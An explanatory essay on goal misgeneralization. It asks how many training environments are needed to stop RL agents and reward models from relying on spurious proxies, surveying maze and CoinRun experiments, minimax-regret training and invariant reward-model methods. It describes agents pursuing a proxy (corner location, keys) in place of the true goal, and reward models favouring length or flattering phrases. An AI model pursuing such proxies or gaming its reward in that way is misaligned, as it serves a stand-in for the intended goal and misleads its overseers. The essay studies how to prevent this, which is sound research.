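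Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze. They trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese in the smaller regions.

These results are consistent with the linear count, since one spurious dimension should require two kinds of environment. They provide little evidence about ruling out many proxies at once, because each experiment varied a single planted correlation and left all others in place. In another maze from the same paper, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Moving the line during training had ruled out location as a proxy but had not separated colour from shape.

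More varied training can also add goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in one or two stages, with goals made up of features, and then rated how strongly the agents favoured each feature. Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more goals. If the two stages shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second stage's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. The order of the stages also mattered, an effect the theorems do not cover because they treat the training environments as a set.

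### When exposing levels are rare

The formula for a finite list assumes that one exposure is enough to eliminate a proxy. One exposure isn't enough in ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward, because a proxy that fails in few levels lowers that average only slightly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this formally.

They call a level (one layout of the game) *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never penalizes pursuing the proxy. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training stops at some policy whose average return is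 within ε of the best possible.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short under the true goal. This policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = ε = 1%, β = 100% and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. Like the nonlinear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

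The proposed alternative is *minimax expected regret*. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training minimizes regret there. Any policy within ε of the optimum of this game is also within ε of the best return under the true goal, for every mix of the available levels (Theorem 2). This holds because a policy that observes the level could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level.

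Minimizing regret works better here than the more familiar aim of maximizing the worst return. If a maze has no path to the cheese, every policy earns zero there, so the worst return is zero whichever goal the agent pursues. The regret in that maze is also zero, so the adversary gains nothing by picking it.

Theorem 2 does not specify a number of environments because the adversary can choose from all levels. The difficulty is instead in finding the levels that expose the proxy.

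### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze on a 15 × 15 grid:

- In "Cheese in the Corner", the goal is the cheese and the proxy is the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.
- In "Cheese on a Dish", the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese.
- In "Keys and Chests", the agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels mostly have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is worthwhile. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

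The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All the test levels were distinguishing. The standard method, *domain randomization*, trains on levels drawn at random from the training distribution. The experimenters compared it with two approximations of minimax regret. The simpler one, PLR⊥, stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains on them. ACCEL also makes edited copies of those levels. Each used either the exact regret, which a graph algorithm computed for every maze, or an estimate based on the agent's best return so far in that level.

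| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursues the proxy until the share reaches about 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Pursues the proxy until the share reaches about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeds at every share above zero; with estimated regret it does worse than domain randomization |

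The threshold for domain randomization depends on the task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. The experiment also shows that agents can train on levels that expose a proxy and still learn it. When 1% of levels expose a given proxy, the formula gives 461 random levels for a 99% chance of meeting at least one of them. Domain randomization generates a new batch of levels for every update, so its agents almost certainly met such levels many times, yet they still learned the proxy in two of the three mazes.

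ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no levels were distinguishing, storing high-regret levels could not help, and the standard edits did not create any distinguishing levels. A variant whose edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones still prevented the failure.

The exception in Keys and Chests comes from the regret estimate. A high return is hard to reach by chance in a level with few chests, so the best return found so far is lower than the best possible return, and the adversary fails to select the levels that matter. Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every level. Such programs exist for small mazes but hardly exist for the tasks people want to train agents on.

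Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions: that training is possible in distinguishing levels once the search finds them, and that the reward favours the true goal in those levels. They note that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert in unfamiliar situations.

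### When the reward itself is learned

The reward for a language model usually comes from another network, called a *reward model*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on it. If the reward model has learned to favour length or flattery, its reward is wrong where that proxy differs from the goal, and minimax regret would train the language model to pursue the proxy. But training a reward model is a prediction problem, so the theory of spurious features applies to it more directly than to training an agent.

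More comparisons from the same distribution don't fix a reward model that relies on a spurious attribute, because the problem comes from the distribution itself. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trace it to two properties. Preferred responses can have more of the attribute on average, or the attribute can correlate with real differences in quality.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give sufficient conditions for identifying what people prefer. One is that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data, which for 20 yes-or-no features means over a million combinations per response. They also tested how correlated features affect a reward model, using a true reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. When the two were uncorrelated in training, the model was right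 on 64.5% of test pairs where they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, it was right on 57.8%, although its accuracy on data like the training data fell by less than two points. The correlation in the full dataset they used is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that data from several environments might allow weaker conditions, but they leave this to future work and give no environment count for reward models.

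### Methods that make reward models invariant

The most direct approach is to specify the spurious attribute. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into bins by one such attribute, for example length, and penalize differences between the bins in the distribution of the model's outputs. Each bin acts as an environment, so this is a form of distribution matching. The environment labels identify the feature to ignore, as the backgrounds do in Waterbirds. A conditional version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

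In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. With an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. This difference is plausible because responses with the phrase were better on average in this dataset, so a model that gave equal scores to responses with and without it would lose accuracy. On film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias for all three topics tested but was also less accurate than the ordinary model on all three.

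In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead specify which features to keep. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers that are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties, which teaches it to ignore differences that have nothing to do with the question.

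Their theorem resembles the count for a finite list because the error depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. With ten causal attributes, increasing the spurious attributes from 100 to 10,000 about doubles the number of examples needed to keep the sampling part of the error the same. The theorem assumes yes-or-no attributes, perfect rewrites, and spurious attributes that do not change when a causal one does. The last assumption is often false. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the tie examples are included partly because of such cases.

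In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) name neither kind of feature. Their network splits its internal representation into two parts and predicts the reward from only one of them. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that makes this possible.

The table compares what each method handled. Moya and colleagues' method adds selected ties to the training data, so the table compares it with adding the same number of randomly chosen ties.

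| Method | Spurious attributes tested | Named in advance? | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | One kind at a time: length, an agreeing phrase, a review topic, or demographic group | Yes | Prompts with the phrase in every response: 92.7% to 19.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 kinds of rewording or irrelevant additions | No, but a language model names the causal ones | Accuracy on the RewardBench test: 81.2% to 87.8% |
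| Yang and colleagues | Length and a fixed opening phrase | No | Accuracy lost to the phrase: 11.4 points to 1.7 |
| Moya and colleagues | Ten simulated features, seven fields of hotel profiles, or one emoji | Someone has to know how to change them | Accuracy with reversed correlations: 74.6% to 92.1% (hotels), 59.3% to 68.4% (emoji) |

A model can be more accurate than another without being much more invariant. On a version of RewardBench with reworded inputs, the model of Srivastava and colleagues beat an earlier augmentation method on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original test, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method, so most of its lead on the reworded inputs was already present on the original ones.

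Yang and colleagues' results are harder to explain with the theory. Their method uses pooled data, and Lin and colleagues proved that such data alone cannot identify the invariant features. The method's training objective also moves everything that predicts preferences into the part that determines the reward, and in Yang and colleagues' test the opening phrase predicted preferences well. The gain may come from an additional penalty that limits how much information this part can hold, or from what the language model had already learned, but neither guarantees that the method will exclude a different spurious attribute.

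Ties supply the missing information one example at a time. In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, two equally good responses whose spurious features differ by a vector d should receive equal scores, so the spurious weights u must satisfy u·d = 0. Each tie provides one equation, much as an additional environment does. If training enforced ties exactly, d_s ties with linearly independent differences would force all d_s spurious weights to zero. In practice, far more ties are needed because each is only one example among many ordinary comparisons. In a simulation with ten spurious features, 100 ties chosen because the model scored their responses most unequally worked as well as about 300 random ties.

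A tie is much easier to make than an environment, but it requires a way to change the spurious features without changing the quality of the response. For the emoji, deleting it was enough. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data, where nobody may have thought to vary the attributes that matter.

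## Is the required number out of reach when proxies are high-dimensional?

Developers can't get enough environments if they rely on ones they happen to find, use methods that compare averages, and face thousands of spurious dimensions. One environment can be enough if they can make every spurious feature independent of the label. For flexible nonlinear models, even a well-designed environment may not be enough without further assumptions about the model or how environments can vary.

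The argument for infeasibility has three premises:

1. Spurious features span very many dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this of complex data, and so do Chen and colleagues.
2. Each environment removes at most one dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this for IRM with linear featurizers, provided that the spurious means are linearly independent.
3. Environments are scarce. Chen and colleagues call IRM's linear count "prohibitive for realistic applications", and Rosenfeld and colleagues think it unlikely that E would exceed d_s.

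If all three premises hold, IRM cannot exclude every spurious feature. The second is a theorem, while the first and third are expectations that neither paper measures.

### Pixels, learned features or directions in use

In the Gaussian model, d_s counts the hidden features that generate an image, not the 150,528 numbers that make up a 224 × 224 colour photograph. For a trained network, the closest equivalents are the features in its last hidden layer. The image network ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these, so a linear classifier trained on them has at most 2,048 spurious directions to exclude.

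Networks may use far fewer dimensions than they are given. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes small networks trained on these 2,048 features, with Waterbirds among the datasets. The test combined the features of two pictures, taking the part inside a small subspace from the first picture and everything else from the second. The output stayed close to the output for the first picture alone, so the rest of the feature space had little effect. However, the subspace can contain both invariant and spurious features, so its dimension does not measure d_s.

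Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They trained networks on data where a shortcut matched the label 90% of the time. They compressed the last layer to 300 dimensions for images and 100 for text, removed a low-dimensional subspace associated with the shortcut, and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data where the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated.

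| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | After removal | ERM trained without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| CelebA | Gender | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | Two exclamation marks | 50% | 63% | 82% |

Removing the subspace recovered all of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds, about three quarters on CelebA, and less than half on the text dataset, where Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the shortcut and the main task overlap. The image results suggest that a single known shortcut occupies few dimensions. But the method needs a label for the shortcut in every training example, so it cannot show how many dimensions unknown shortcuts occupy.

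*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searched for unknown spurious features in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Human labellers confirmed 322 harmful spurious features in 233 classes. An earlier method with weaker criteria had found 630 in 357 classes. If each feature is a separate dimension, the linear count is 323 or 631 environments, one more than the number of features. Both counts are probably too low, because a person had to recognize each feature, but they are much closer to the width of the last layer than to the number of pixels.

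The number of spurious dimensions also depends on where they are counted. In one experiment in *Complexity Matters* (2024), the shortcut was a function of degree ten, so it combined at least ten yes-or-no inputs. The trained network split into two largely separate groups of neurons, one for the shortcut and one for the intended function. The shortcut therefore has at least ten dimensions at the input but could be a single feature deeper in the network.

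The relevant d_s counts every spurious direction that training *could* use. If it counted only the directions that a trained model does use, it would never exceed one for a linear classifier with two classes, which uses exactly one direction, given by its weights. In the earlier example with spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1), IRM used only the direction z₁ + z₂, yet two environments were not enough, because training could choose that direction after the environments were fixed. Measurements on a finished model therefore give at best a lower limit on d_s.

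### Ten thousand dimensions under different assumptions

Even if d_s is 10,000, the number of environments needed depends on the method and the assumptions about the data. The counts below assume unlimited data from each environment.

| Method | Main assumptions | Environments for d_s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Spurious averages in general position | 10,001, or 10,002 if the variances differ |
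| Subspace recovery from averages | Same, with no condition on the variances | 10,001 |
| The same with 10 classes | Spurious averages vary separately for each class | 1,001 |
| The same with 1,000 classes | Same | 11 |
| Iterative feature matching | Invariant covariance fixed; spurious covariances partly random | 123, if ten per round are enough |
| Subspace recovery from covariances | Invariant covariance fixed; spurious variance changes | 2 |
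| Search among listed variables | Each variable observed separately; every wrong subset changes between environments | 2 |

The second premise therefore holds for methods that learn from one average per environment. It holds for all methods if the label has two mirrored classes and the spurious variances are the same in every environment, because the data then contain no other information to use. Otherwise, the premise reflects a limitation of the method.

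The methods that need fewer environments have drawbacks. Matching covariances can fail when the invariant features shift, as in the example of hospitals with patients of different ages. Using many classes has a similar risk. Wang and colleagues note that a feature that is spurious for one class may be essential for another, and their method has to discard it for both. Searching a list of variables doesn't work for photographs or text, where no such list exists.

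### One designed environment

The linear count also assumes that the environments are unremarkable. In the Gaussian model, a single well-chosen environment is enough for any d_s, even with ordinary training. The log-odds of the label in environment e are

log(η/(1 − η)) + (2/σ_c²)·μ_c·z_c + (2/σ_e²)·μ_e·z_s

where the second term comes from the invariant features and the third from the spurious ones. Suppose that in one environment every spurious feature is independent of the label, so μ_e = 0. The third term disappears, and what remains is the optimal invariant predictor. ERM with logistic loss and unlimited data recovers these log-odds exactly, because they are a linear function of the features. It gives all 10,000 spurious features a weight of zero without any invariance penalty.

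This does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues' lower bound, which requires linearly independent means. A set of vectors that includes the zero vector is never linearly independent.

If an environment with spurious means μ is pooled in equal parts with its mirror image, where the means are −μ, the spurious features have the same distribution for both labels. The environment with reversed signs in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues is such a mirror image.

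If developers add the designed environment to a large ordinary dataset, the pooled data still contain the spurious correlation, and ERM uses it again. IRM doesn't have this problem when the variances are equal. A spurious direction p must satisfy p·μ_e = μ̃ in every environment, and the designed environment forces μ̃ to be zero. A direction that meets this condition therefore can't help predict the label in training, so one designed environment and one ordinary environment are enough.

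With finite data, the number of dimensions matters again because it affects how many examples are needed. Consider a classifier whose weights are the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Let all variances be 1, and let the invariant signal have length 1. With n examples from the designed environment, chance alone gives the spurious weights a combined length of about √(d_s/n). If d_s = 10,000, this length is about 1 with 10,000 examples, which matches the length of the invariant weights, and about 0.1 with a million examples. Developers can often get a million examples more easily than 10,001 suitable environments.

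### What the design requires

One way to make spurious features independent of the label is to set each feature at random, which requires knowing and controlling them all. The other is to set the label at random. If a photographer chooses a scene first and then flips a coin to decide whether to put a cow or a camel in it, the label is independent of everything about the scene, including properties that nobody has listed. Randomized medical trials use the same principle.

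Random assignment cannot remove features that the target causes. For example, cows and camels leave different footprints, and a classifier could learn to rely on those. The spurious features in the Gaussian model also depend on the label, so assigning the label by coin flip would not remove this dependence. One would have to control the features themselves.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random makes its position independent of the right-hand end of the level, the walls and everything else fixed beforehand. Random placement doesn't separate the coin's colour from its shape, because both move with the coin. Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line left the same ambiguity between colour and shape. The design therefore requires knowing the intended goal and being able to vary its attributes separately.

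### Found environments are scarce

The third premise is plausible for data that nobody designed. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues trained on tumour scans from three hospitals, bird recordings from nine microphones and animal pictures from 243 wildlife cameras. All three numbers are below even the 323 environments suggested by the ImageNet count.

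Their theory shows that the shortage matters even when future environments come from the same source and only the average error counts. They assume a linear model in which p features vary between environments. Some of these are useful everywhere, such as signs of habitat in a picture's background, and the others are spurious. With unlimited data from E < p environments, the expected excess error of ordinary training is at least

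K · (1 − E/p)

where K is the excess error of a predictor that ignores all p features. For 243 cameras and p = 10,000, the bound is about 98% of K. The problem is that each camera has only one combination of habitat and incidental background, so the model cannot tell which of the two matters.

Gao and colleagues then used domain knowledge to randomize the features they considered spurious while keeping the useful ones. They pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species, varied the colour of the tissue stain, and mixed bird calls into other recordings from the same region. In their linear model, such changes remove the spurious features entirely, and the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/E once there are enough environments for the *useful* features. The table gives results in new environments, with animals and birds scored by macro F1, which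 gives each species equal weight.

| Task | Training environments | Best other method | Selective randomization | Randomizing habitat too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 243 cameras | 33.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Tumours | 3 hospitals | 75.3% accuracy | 90.5% accuracy | – |
| Birds | 9 microphones | 31.8 | 37.8 | 33.7 |

Knowing that stain colour was a likely shortcut was enough to achieve the large gain for tumours without additional hospitals. The last column shows that randomizing too much lowers performance, since habitat helps to identify a species. These results measure average performance, so they don't show that the models dropped every spurious feature.

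### Generated environments are plentiful but limited

For agents trained in simulators, the number of features the generator varies independently of the goal matters, not the number of levels. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, but these counted as only one environment because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Suppose a generator has 20 settings, and each setting shifts the averages of the spurious features by an amount proportional to its value. The differences in these averages between levels then lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions, however many levels the generator produces. If d_s is 10,000, the averages stay the same across levels along at least 9,980 directions. An invariance method has no basis for rejecting a feature along one of these directions if it helps to predict the reward. Adding settings helps because each new setting can make the averages vary along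 another direction.

A generator that varies the right feature can easily produce enough informative levels. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, which would be 2,000 out of 100,000 levels. Ordinary random training needed 10% in two of the grid mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which would be 10,000.

Even so, training removes a proxy more gradually than the linear count suggests. In the linear theory, a location proxy is one direction, which a single suitable environment excludes completely. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 versions of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, agents trained with a larger share of informative levels or a stronger method succeeded for more of the positions. Training for much longer did little to make up for rare informative levels, and in the maze with the dish it made ordinary random training only slightly more robust.

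### The covering bound for nonlinear models

A nonlinear model can ignore spurious features near the training data and use them elsewhere, so Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments have to approximately cover the space of possible ones. The cost of covering follows from volumes. In d dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^d. Covering a ball with balls of half its radius therefore takes at least 2^d of them:

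| Dimensions | Minimum number of half-size balls |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

This arithmetic applies to the predictor constructed in Theorem 6.1 at ordinary signal strengths. With 100 spurious dimensions, variances of 1 and ε = 1.5, the predictor ignores the spurious features inside balls of radius √150 ≈ 12.2. Suppose the possible spurious means have lengths of up to √500 ≈ 22.4, or about 2.2 per dimension. The spurious features then extend to about √600 ≈ 24.5 from the origin, twice the radius of a ball. Covering that region takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ balls, and each training environment supplies two, so the predictor needs at least 2⁹⁹ environments, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

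Designing the environments does not by itself avoid this bound. In a single environment that randomizes all spurious features, the examples, rather than the environments, must cover the space of spurious features. With unlimited data, ERM would find the invariant predictor even among nonlinear models, but any real dataset leaves almost all of a 100-dimensional space empty.

Structure in the environments or the model can avoid this exponential growth. The exponent is the number of directions in which environments can differ, so if only ten of the 100 directions ever vary, the minimum falls to 1,024. If the score is a sum of 100 separate functions, one for each spurious feature, then one environment that randomizes every feature over its full range tests all 100 functions at once, and their combinations don't need separate coverage. For a smooth family of environments with finitely many possible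 inputs, Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM constraint, without any covering.

Training favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias may also help. The covering argument alone would also rule out ordinary image classification, since no dataset covers the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. Classifiers still work on new pictures from the same source because of this bias. If a network depends only on a small subspace, as the experiments on simplicity bias suggest, shifts outside it do no harm, and only the dimensions inside it need covering.

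But the favoured subspace can be the spurious one. Held-out examples would reveal a bad choice on data from the same source, but not when the shift is absent from all available data.

Pretraining on varied data seems to help in practice. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model CLIP on the three hospitals. Its accuracy in new hospitals was 96.0% without targeted randomization and 97.1% with it. So three training environments were nearly enough for this task, although the result doesn't show which spurious features the model had stopped using or whether a different stain would make it use one again.

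### When each side is right

The case that the required number is out of reach is strongest for found data. If training can use thousands of spurious directions, the environments differ only in their averages, and the predictor has to work under any future combination of shifts, then the linear count applies and a few hundred environments are too few. Nonlinear models make the problem worse unless something restricts how they behave away from the training data. Human preference data often come close to this case, because attributes such as clarity and length change together and nobody can assign them independently.

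The argument fails when developers can vary the intended target independently of everything else that predicts the reward. The number of environments then no longer depends on d_s, and random assignment also handles contextual proxies nobody has thought of. The answer can also change if developers accept a weaker guarantee. Protecting against only stronger versions of the shifts seen in training requires no minimum number of environments, and the number needed to exclude a fixed list of proxies grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

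Abdel Sadek and colleagues also argue that a more capable AI should be a better adversary, able to find or construct the rare levels that expose a proxy. Environment design would then become easier as the risk from misdirected capability grows. But no adversary can expose a proxy that agrees with the goal in every level the simulator can represent.
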